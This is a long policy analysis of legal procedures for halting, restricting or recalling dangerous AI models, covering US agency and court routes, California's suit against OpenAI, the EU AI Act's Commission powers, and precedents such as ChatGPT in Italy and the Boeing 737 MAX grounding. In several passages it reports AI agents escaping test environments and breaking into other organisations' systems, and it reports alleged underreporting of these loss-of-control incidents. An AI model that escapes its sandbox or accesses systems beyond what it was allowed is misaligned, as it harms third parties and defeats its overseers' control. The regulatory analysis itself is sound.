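An AI regulator could copy much of this, especially the duty to talk to the company first and the brief explanation that comes with the order, but not the deadlines. The whole June halt lasted 18 days, so under the FDA's deadlines Commerce could have ended it before a full explanation was due. A 30-day wait is also less disruptive for a drug that is not yet on sale than for a model that businesses use every hour. And FDA staff review the company's response to the agency's own hold, which is tolerable in an agency with decades of practice but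 would be a weakness in a new one.

### An agency that orders, or an agency that sues

The FDA can impose a clinical hold first and hear the company's objections afterwards. By contrast, when the Consumer Product Safety Commission wants emergency action against an imminently hazardous product, it must ask a federal court to seize the product or restrain the company.

Whether the agency can order a halt itself or has to sue for one matters most while the dispute is unresolved. If it can give the order, the developer has to stop deploying the model during the dispute, and a mistaken order does harm before anyone corrects it. If it has to sue, the public bears the risk for as long as the model stays in use.

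Letting the agency order a halt itself also means that the developer has to sue to challenge it, and the developer may be afraid to. Anthropic never sued over the June order, although a customer did. A company that needs the same officials' goodwill for its next release has a strong reason to negotiate quietly, so courts may never review even a poorly supported order. If the agency instead has to sue for a halt, it must show a judge its evidence before the model goes offline, which should discourage weak cases.

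A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. An order issued without hearing the other side lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can extend it once, for the same length, for good cause. But judges seldom know much about jailbreaks, and an attack may be only hours away. Interest in a more direct power than a court order grew after the Hugging Face break-in. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

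### California v. OpenAI

California's suit of 16 November shows how a state can go to court when it has no AI statute that lets it order a halt. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court under two general laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials ask a court to end a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

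According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI deliberately tested models without the safeguards it puts on public versions, in an environment it should have known was flawed. The state alleges that in the weeks before the break-in, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out. The Attorney General also argues that OpenAI misled people by promising strict control. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

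The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up related profits, repay improperly obtained money, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties for the two defendants would total only $400,000. A judge could instead count every misled customer, and the total would be far larger. For a halting procedure, the court orders matter more than the money. They target how OpenAI develops and tests its models, but the claims as reported don't ask the court to take ChatGPT offline.

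The deception claim is more familiar, because courts often compare a company's promises with its conduct. The nuisance claim is harder. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, which a judge might see as an injury to one company and its customers. Bonta answers that anything connected to the internet could be the next target.

The suit came almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. The office says OpenAI responded with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with the office. Most of the delay therefore came before any judge was involved. Requiring an agency to sue works much better if the agency can compel the developer to hand over logs within days.

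The case is still at an early stage. Bonta explained his reasons for suing in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and reports up to that date mention no ruling.

### The checks in Anthropic's framework

Anthropic lists several checks on an agency with power over unsafe models, and says lawmakers can "mix and match" them. Each check would make a wrongful halt less likely but could also leave a dangerous model in use.

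If the rules were enforced through the courts, the agency would have to sue to get a remedy. The model would stay online while officials gathered evidence and a judge considered it, which could take months if the developer resisted as California says OpenAI did.

Anthropic would allow provisional remedies for "imminent catastrophic risks", which expire after a set period unless a court upholds them. These would cover most emergencies, but a danger that grows slowly, such as a model that steadily speeds up weapons research, might never look imminent. A dangerous model could also return to use because the judge was late, so the developer would benefit from any delay it caused. The FDA does the opposite and continues a hold if the agency is late, but that gives officials a reason to delay. A sensible compromise would end the halt if the agency failed to file on time, and let the judge extend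 it for a few days if the court needed longer.

If the agency could act only on the four listed violations, it could do nothing about a jailbreak that appeared the week after a favourable review, and the next risk report might be almost six months away. It also could not act on intelligence that a foreign spy agency had obtained access, unless an evaluator took that into account. Lawmakers could keep most of the protection this limit provides by letting the agency demand an urgent reassessment from the evaluator.

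The duty to treat developers consistently is the check most clearly aimed at what Anthropic says happened in June. It would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards. A developer could exploit this by arguing that its rival's model is just as dangerous, and keep its own model online while officials compared the two. The wording also omits safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same capabilities but different safeguards, so treating them identically would make little sense. Consistency should mean applying the same test to each model in the form its developer deploys. Officials should also be free to act on the first proven case while they investigate the others.

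In an expedited judicial review, a judge who has two days to understand a technical dispute may side with whoever explains it better, and a large developer can afford excellent experts. The judge could then lift a justified halt. A court-appointed specialist who had already read the evaluator's report would reduce that risk.

If lawmakers adopted every check in its strictest form, the agency would struggle to halt a deployment quickly. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such limits, but Rozenshtein and Cato, who don't share that interest, also want Congress to set clear standards for the government. Court enforcement combined with a short provisional order seems the best compromise, because it lets officials act in emergencies but still requires them to prove their case.

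### Is a halt a prior restraint?

A developer could argue that a halt violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech even if the procedure is otherwise fair. Courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order that blocks speech before it happens, is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Under the standard associated with that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

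The argument for applying this to models is that people use them to write and learn, and the First Amendment protects readers as well as speakers. An order to switch off a model blocks all its future answers, most of them harmless. An estimated 7% chance of a cyberattack would fall far short of certain and immediate damage.

Mark and Scher, who believe it is in the public interest to restrict dangerous models, accept part of this. They think courts would probably protect a model's answers as the speech of the person using it. They doubt that courts would protect the weights, which are instructions to a machine and which no human can read as an argument. But they see a licensing system for releases as a milder kind of restraint than a ban on publication. Courts accept it if the law provides four safeguards:

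- clear standards for approval or refusal;
- a prompt decision;
- access to judicial review;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

They add that the government can regulate what software does without censoring what it expresses. Courts have upheld limits on code for copying protected films and for making untraceable guns. If a rule singles out a topic, such as instructions for biological weapons, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test is difficult to meet, but the government met it in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court let it ban training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful activities, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

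This is a good answer for a narrow measure. A filter that blocks help with weapons clearly selects by topic, but it leaves nearly all other speech unaffected. Switching off the whole model treats every topic equally but blocks far more harmless speech, so a court might ask why a filter would not have been enough. Choosing the mildest measure that works would therefore also put officials in a stronger position under the First Amendment.

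The June order would have done badly on the four safeguards. Lutnick published no standards, set no deadline for a decision, and did not put the burden on the government in his letter. The export statute also restricts judicial review. Beier and MacCarthy's licensing plan puts the burden on the developer, so it could fail the safeguard that places it on the government. The safeguards apply only if courts treat the rule as a restraint on speech rather than a neutral product rule. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had not decided how the First Amendment applies to software or to models' answers.

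### A sample timetable

The timetable below is an illustration, not an existing or proposed law. It combines a short agency order with a duty to go to court. A case is urgent if waiting ten days for the developer's answer would push the risk over the legal limit.

| Step | Urgent case | Ordinary case |
|---|---|---|
| The agency sends written reasons, the evidence and the measure it proposes | Hour 0 | Day 0 |
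| The developer disputes the finding, shows a fix or proposes a milder measure | By hour 12 | By day 10 |
| An evaluator reports on a repeat of the tests | By day 3, after the decision | By day 15, before the decision |
| An official outside the investigating team decides | By hour 24 | By day 20 |
| The case goes to court | The agency files by day 4, or the halt ends | The developer may appeal by day 30 |
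| A judge rules | By day 8, with one extension of up to three days | By day 50 |

If an attack is already under way, the agency could order the halt at hour 0 and hear the developer during the next 24 hours. The agency would give any classified evidence to a reviewer with a security clearance and tell the developer that it had done so. Twelve hours is enough to rerun a set of prompts but not to build a precise filter, so the developer would need the option of offering a crude one. If the judge allowed the halt to continue after day 8, a full hearing would follow.

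If officials had given Anthropic written notice at 1 pm on Friday 12 June instead of the reported 90-minute ultimatum, Anthropic would have had until 1 am to answer, and an official would have decided by 1 pm on Saturday. Fable 5 would have stayed online about 15 hours longer. Commerce would then have had to present its evidence to a court by Tuesday 16 June, and a judge would normally have ruled by 20 June, ten days before the government lifted the actual order.

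## The European Union's power to restrict or withdraw a model

The European Union gave the European Commission, its executive arm, the power to halt a dangerous model in the AI Act of 2024, while US lawmakers are still debating who should have that power. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

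A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, such as Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of the law, defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the models. Developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks.

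The Act applies to any "provider", its term for a developer, that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. American developers are therefore covered. For models that were on the market before August 2025, full enforcement begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

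### Models and AI systems

The Act treats a model separately from an AI system, which is a finished product such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. Under Article 79, national market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, deal with AI systems that present a risk. If an authority finds that such a system breaks the Act, it can require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, and it must tell the Commission and the other member states, which may object. Data-protection authorities have separate powers.

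Only the Commission enforces the rules on models. A national authority that found a hiring tool unsafe could remove the tool, but it would have to leave any action against the underlying model to the Commission.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). The amendment did not change the Commission's powers over models. According to a European Commission explanation of the changes, it gave the AI Office oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The same office may therefore now supervise both a chatbot and the model it runs on.

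### From an alert to a recall

Under *Article 90* of the Act, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs the votes of a simple majority of the panel, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 experts would have to agree. The Commission then informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can use its other powers to investigate. It can also investigate without an alert.

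The Commission would usually begin by asking for documents. Under Article 91, it must state the request's legal basis and purpose, what information it wants, the deadline it has chosen, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

*Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model, after consulting the Board, to check whether the provider is complying if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which helps keep test questions secret. Evaluators could use this access to test a model both with and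 without its safeguards.

The Commission can hire outside experts for the work. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert in writing.

*Article 93* then lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request.

| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as documentation | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
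| Mitigation, such as a better filter | The same, and an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level |
| Restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |

The Act's definitions, written for AI systems, give "withdrawal" a narrower meaning than it has in ordinary speech. A withdrawal keeps a product from reaching more customers, while a recall takes back or disables what customers already have. For a hosted model, a recall would resemble what Anthropic did on 12 June.

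The threshold of "serious and substantiated concern" therefore applies to mitigation but not to the stricter measures in the last row. Under a literal reading, the Commission would have to evaluate a model before asking for a new filter, but could ask the provider to withdraw the model without evaluating it. EU judges would probably reject that reading in an ordinary case, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and the Commission would struggle to show that a withdrawal was necessary if it lacked the evidence to justify a filter. An evaluation will normally come first, but the wording allows the Commission to skip it in an emergency.

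The Act does not define "serious" or "substantiated". The words most naturally mean that the possible harm must be large and the evidence solid, so a frightening report that nobody had reproduced would not be enough. The Act gives no probability or level of damage, which makes its standard about as vague as the "unreasonable risk" standard that New York dropped. The main difference is that the Commission must test the model before finding that the standard is met.

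Before any of these requests, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. During the dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A provider would often prefer this to a formal request, since it gets to propose the remedy. The Commission can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments, the measures don't work, the Commission relied on misleading information, or the model's systemic risk changes significantly.

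### What a provider risks by refusing

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request made under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules for models, giving misleading information and refusing access for an evaluation. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For any company large enough to face California's $1 million penalty, the European maximum is at least 15 times higher.

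However, the Commission cannot itself switch the model off, so a provider willing to pay the fine could keep it running. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would make continued refusal more expensive each day, but only in a sentence about how to set the amount, and it gives no daily rate.

### The right to reply

A provider that faces a halt gets some of its rights from an older law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products. *Article 94* of the AI Act applies Article 18 of that regulation to providers of general-purpose models. According to a recital to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, this is a safeguard for cases where the Act's own procedural rights are insufficient.

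Article 18 requires the authority to state the exact grounds for a measure, notify the company without delay, and tell it how and by when it can appeal. Before taking the measure, the authority must give the company at least 10 working days to respond. The authority can skip this step if health, safety or another public interest makes the measure too urgent to wait, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

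Fines have a separate procedure. The Commission first sends the provider its preliminary findings. Under the implementing regulation, the provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and may use up to 50 pages, plus evidence. It can request an extension before the deadline, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving those findings. It gets the documents they mention, with business secrets blacked out. Only named outside lawyers and technical experts may see the unredacted file, and they cannot share it with the provider. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold some documents even from them, and nobody gets access to its internal papers.

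These rules protect companies that give evidence against a competitor, but they could make a technical dispute harder to resolve. If a rival reported a jailbreak and claimed that its testing method was a business secret, the engineers repairing the flaw might receive a redacted version of the report. The rules on the file also apply only when the Commission is seeking to impose a fine. A provider that faced only a withdrawal request would be entitled to know the grounds for it, but would have to rely on the general right of access in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to see the evidence.

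The Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine, so the courts provide the independent check. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A provider could also ask the EU courts to annul a withdrawal decision, but the decision would stay in force during the case unless the provider persuaded a judge to suspend it.

### How fast the Commission could act

No article sets a total time for the ordinary route. Suppose the AI Office gave a provider one week to send documents, spent three weeks testing the model, and then allowed the minimum 10 working days for a reply. It could request a withdrawal after about six weeks, plus any time spent on dialogue or consulting the Board. In the hospital example, the risk from an unrepaired flaw would reach the 2% limit after four days.

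The Commission can act much faster in an emergency. Article 5(3) of its implementing regulation allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act (a prima facie infringement).

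Interim measures resemble the US order of June in some ways. The Commission could act within days on incomplete evidence, and Article 5(3) sets no end date for the measure. It also doesn't require a prior hearing, although the older product law should give the provider one soon afterwards. But the Commission would need to identify a rule that the provider seemed to have broken, which Lutnick did not have to do. This might not be hard for a truly dangerous model, because a provider that had left a grave risk in place would probably have failed in its duty to reduce it.

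A provider could argue that the Commission had no authority to create this power. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation, which ranks below the Act, under Articles 92 and 101 of the Act. Those articles authorise it to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, but neither mentions interim measures. When EU lawmakers wanted the Commission to have such a power over online platforms, they put it in the Digital Services Act itself. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model without a prior evaluation, so Article 5(3) only explains how it would do so urgently. That reply is reasonable, but a request backed by a later fine is not quite the same as an immediate order. The first company to receive such an order would have good reason to challenge the Commission's authority in court.

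Lawmakers could remove the doubt by writing interim measures into the Act, with an expiry date and a deadline for the hearing.

The AI Office also has few people for the work. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Outside experts can help, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* that the EU was aiming to have extra capacity to evaluate models by 2027. A small office could probably read a jailbreak report and order a short halt. Evaluating several leading models at once would be harder, and the office would need to do that if a developer argued that its rivals' models were equally dangerous.

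### The first inquiries

By early September, the Commission had taken its first step by requesting information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright from selected developers, which it did not name. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers it had already been talking to closely. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that one subject of the requests was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

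OpenAI and Anthropic then became the main targets, after agents built on their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both. The companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Five days earlier, the scientific panel had held a special meeting on models escaping control, according to the European Commission. The panel's experts warned that leading developers had inadequate safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported. None of the published accounts mentions a qualified alert.

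On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January. The newest account, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), dates from 6 December and quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed only that officials had sent requests for information and were assessing the replies. So as far as is publicly known, four months after its powers began, the Commission was still at the Article 91 stage, requesting information from both companies. Opening proceedings would not halt anything by itself, since proceedings end in either a fine or a decision to close the case.

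This slow start is weak evidence of how the Commission would handle an emergency. Both companies had already disclosed the break-ins and said they were fixing the causes, and nobody has reported that the Commission thought a model on sale was about to cause serious harm.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

OpenAI and Anthropic can defend themselves by citing Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes his comments alongside those of an unnamed Commission official, who accepted that the Commission would not enforce the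 Act in the testing phase. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The OpenAI break-in affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but not whether the Act lets it. An exemption for testing would be odd if it protected a company from the results of a badly run test. But the Act is product law. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says that the Act relies on concepts such as "placing on the market", and that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

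The Commission has two better arguments. One is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A test that reaches a live company's servers is arguably no longer a laboratory test, though a judge might consider that the developers meant to keep it isolated.

The other is that the Act's duties start before release. The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. If testing were completely exempt, a duty to manage risks during training would mean little. Scannell's side could answer that the duty only becomes enforceable once the provider sells the model, when officials can look back at how the provider managed the risks. This would fit the text fairly well and would still exclude a research model that the provider never released.

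On that reading, the exemption for work before release could apply differently to the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. It would be a weak defence for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market, and a stronger one for the unreleased research system. Bloomberg's sources suggested partly avoiding this problem by treating the incidents as evidence that the companies' risk assessments had failed during internal research.

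The Commission has already taken a fairly broad view of the duty to report incidents. Soares reports that it acknowledged OpenAI had not filed a required report under the Act about an incident in May, when models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing code. If fined, OpenAI could argue that the May incident and the Hugging Face break-in both happened before the Commission's power to fine began in August 2026. But the underlying duties had applied for a year by then, and a failure that continued into August would be easier to punish.

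Even if the Commission wins this argument, a recall would do little about an accident in testing, because there may be no product to take off the market. A remedy that controls how the developer tests would best fit the 2026 incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the provider had fixed its safety problems. That would be a mitigation measure, so the higher threshold would apply, and the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated concern.

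### If the provider leaves the market

A provider could also avoid a long dispute by taking the model off the EU market. This would achieve most of what a withdrawal request from the Commission could, since Article 93 deals with availability on that market. But someone in another country could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon, while the hospital's own security team would have lost access to it. A halt limited to Europe might therefore prevent only a small share of the expected loss from cyberattacks. Leaving would make even less difference if the provider had published the weights.

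A company that left the European market could still be fined for its earlier conduct. The Commission has five years from the day the conduct ended to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years. The fine could be difficult to collect if the company no longer had assets or customers in Europe.

Pandit pointed out that a provider could avoid a restriction more easily by announcing that it has shut down one model and is using another. A measure that names only the old model would not cover the replacement, which may have the same weakness. The Commission could reduce this problem by accepting commitments about how a company tests and protects all its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have already signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards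 when risks are no longer acceptable.

The leading developers are more likely to delay their European releases than to abandon such a large market. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, expects some advanced models to arrive in Europe a few weeks later than elsewhere while companies check that they comply. The Commission may hesitate to enforce the rules. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in the same article that the Trump administration could treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

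The Commission can ask a provider to take a model off the market, but Article 93 does not let it make a provider keep one there. When Anthropic cut off its European customers in June to comply with the American order, the Act gave the Commission no way to restore their access. Virkkunen said in July that Europeans must be able to use models with strong hacking abilities, as well as be safe from them.

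## Conditions for ending a halt

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied "until further notice", and the EU's rule on interim measures sets no end date. A developer under such an order can fix its model and still not know when it may redeploy it or what else officials will require first.

Officials can write the conditions for ending a halt into the order that starts it. The order would list what the developer must do, name who will check the work, and set a deadline for the check. It would expire on a set date unless officials renewed it, and it would restore users' access in stages where that is safe. Regulators have ended halts of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok and the Boeing 737 MAX, and each case lacked at least one of these parts.

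### Writing the ending into the order

Each condition should address the violation that officials found. If a jailbreak makes a model write working attacks on business software, the developer should have to show that the jailbreak no longer works. Lending the government computing power for joint research may be useful, but it doesn't fix the flaw.

A condition also needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the order requires the jailbreak to succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the probability of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts would be 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. So about 300 attempts without a success would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Twenty attempts would prove little, because a filter that fails 10% of the time would have about a 12% chance of passing that test. The evaluator should also test variations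 of the jailbreak, because attackers will try them.

The order should include a rule for late evaluations. Continuing the halt, as the FDA does with clinical holds, would penalize the developer for the evaluator's delay, while lifting it completely would expose the public to an untested repair. A reasonable compromise is to expand access by one stage, for example from nobody to vetted customers, until the evaluator reports.

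A halt's expiry date matters most for bargaining. If a halt costs a developer $20 million a day and the developer expects it to last another 30 days unless it cooperates, it would be rational to concede anything worth less than $600 million to resume deployment tomorrow, even if the concession had nothing to do with the flaw. If the halt expired in five days, the developer would concede at most $100 million. Officials don't have to plan this, because a company that is losing money will volunteer concessions, as Anthropic may have done to redeploy Fable 5.

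An expiry date does little to limit a halt if officials can renew the order just by signing it. Before renewing it, they should have to show a judge which conditions the developer has not met.

### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, came closest to this approach. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats and may have exposed some payment details. On 30 March, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect on receipt and gave OpenAI 20 days to respond. OpenAI blocked its Italian users.

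OpenAI's managers met the Italian regulator, the Garante, by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. Seven were due by 30 April, and the regulator would suspend the halt as soon as OpenAI met them. They included a public notice about the use of personal data in training, tools for people to object to that use or have false information corrected or deleted, and an age gate. The other two were an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and a plan for proper age checks by 31 May.

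The nine conditions addressed failings that the regulator had identified when it imposed the halt, such as the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data. None concerned the bug, which OpenAI had already fixed. The regulator agreed to restore access once the urgent problems were resolved, while it continued to investigate past violations.

Verification was the weak point. OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned the same day, 29 days after the order. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the regulator's statement, which relied on OpenAI's own note about what it had done. At least one measure fell short of what the regulator had asked for, which was a gate that excluded minors by their stated age. OpenAI's gate admitted anyone aged 13 to 17 who claimed to have a parent's consent. OpenAI also said it was still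 researching how to correct false information about people, and offered a form for requesting deletion. Eighteen months later, the regulator said the accuracy problem was far from solved.

The information campaign went worse. OpenAI gave a newspaper interview and bought space in two papers without agreeing the content with the Garante, which objected but left ChatGPT online. The regulator's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) imposed a €15 million fine on OpenAI, including €5.68 million for the campaign. A fine was the right kind of penalty, because a second halt over newspaper notices would have been disproportionate. But it came almost 18 months after the missed deadline and did not remain in force.

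The Court of Rome (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judge held that the Italian regulator should have handed the case to Ireland's data-protection authority, which had become responsible for OpenAI in February 2024 after the company set up an Irish subsidiary. The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the rules. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up those questions (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026). The ruling concerned the fine and did not affect the 2023 halt, but it shows that a penalty for breaking the conditions for ending a halt can be annulled if the regulator lacks the power to impose it.

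### DeepSeek in South Korea and Italy

The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot in South Korea on 15 January 2025. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, soon found that DeepSeek was sending users' data, including the text they typed, abroad without their consent. The regulator estimated that this may have affected about 1.5 million people, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

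DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean app stores on 15 February at the regulator's suggestion. This stopped new downloads, but existing users kept the service, and an official advised them not to type in personal information (Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*). The withdrawal did not stop these users' data from going abroad. DeepSeek did not block the transfer of typed text until 10 April, according to Radio Free Asia.

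The regulator published its findings on 24 April. It recommended that DeepSeek delete the text it had already transferred, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, and publish its privacy policy in Korean. DeepSeek had ten days to accept. If it did, the recommendations would become binding, and it would have to report its progress within 60 days. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* quotes an official as saying that the company could decide for itself when to resume downloads, because it had suspended them voluntarily.

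DeepSeek resumed app downloads in Korea on 28 April, after 72 days. By then it had a Korean privacy policy, an age check and a way for users to keep their text out of training. The regulator had inspected some of these changes, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports an official saying that the regulator had not yet verified the data deletion. Deletion was the most direct remedy for the violation, so it should have been a condition for returning.

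In Italy, by contrast, DeepSeek responded to questions about its data practices by saying that it did not operate in the Italian market and that EU privacy law did not apply to it. The Garante blocked it on 30 January 2025, and the block was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026). The paper attributes the difference between Italy and South Korea partly to the South Korean regulator's reputation for tough enforcement and partly to how much DeepSeek wanted each market.

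DeepSeek's attitude explains the block better than the lack of an expiry date does. But the company did rewrite its privacy policy for Europe in February 2025 and appoint an EU representative in May. If the Garante had needed to renew the block every few months, it would have had to explain which problems remained.

### Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent formal notices to X and xAI, and thought their replies relied too much on users reporting abuse.

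Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, saying that X had put the required safeguards in place. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing its steps against misuse, and warned that it would block Grok again if violations continued.

Both governments set conditions for Grok's return that concerned only the original problem. But their announcements relied on what X had done or promised, without published test results. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain who tried Grok in late January found that it still sometimes made sexualised images of people, even when told the subjects had not consented. The safeguards may have worked differently in Malaysia and Indonesia. An evaluator could have checked this in a day or two at most by running a few hundred image requests there.

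### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes in five months had killed 346 people. In both, an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA's order set no conditions for returning the plane to service and applied until the agency changed or withdrew it.

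Boeing was already working on new software and hoped the aircraft would return to service fairly quickly. But in June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found another computer fault that the new software did not address, and reviewers later raised concerns about the wiring. If the FAA had accepted a letter from Boeing, as the Garante accepted one from OpenAI, the aircraft might have flown again with a fault that nobody outside the company had looked for.

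In August 2020, the FAA published draft conditions for ending the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX and invited public comments. It issued the final version on 18 November, when it lifted the grounding. Airlines had to install software that compares readings from two sensors and can't keep pushing the nose down, update the cockpit displays, reroute some wiring, and test the sensors. They then had to fly each aircraft without passengers before putting it back into service. Pilots needed new simulator training. Before the FAA lifted the grounding, its pilots flew the modified aircraft, and regulators from Canada, Brazil and the EU helped evaluate the new procedures.

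The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 616 days. If the order had expired every 60 days, the agency would have had to renew it ten times. This would have been a small burden because Boeing had no approved repair yet, and the FAA would have told airlines at each renewal what was still unresolved.

### Why some returns were quick

| Case | Trigger | Notice | Main conditions | Who verified the fix | Length |
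|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data leak, then wider privacy failings | None; the order took effect on receipt | Privacy notice, ways to object, age gate | Garante, from OpenAI's letter | 29 days |
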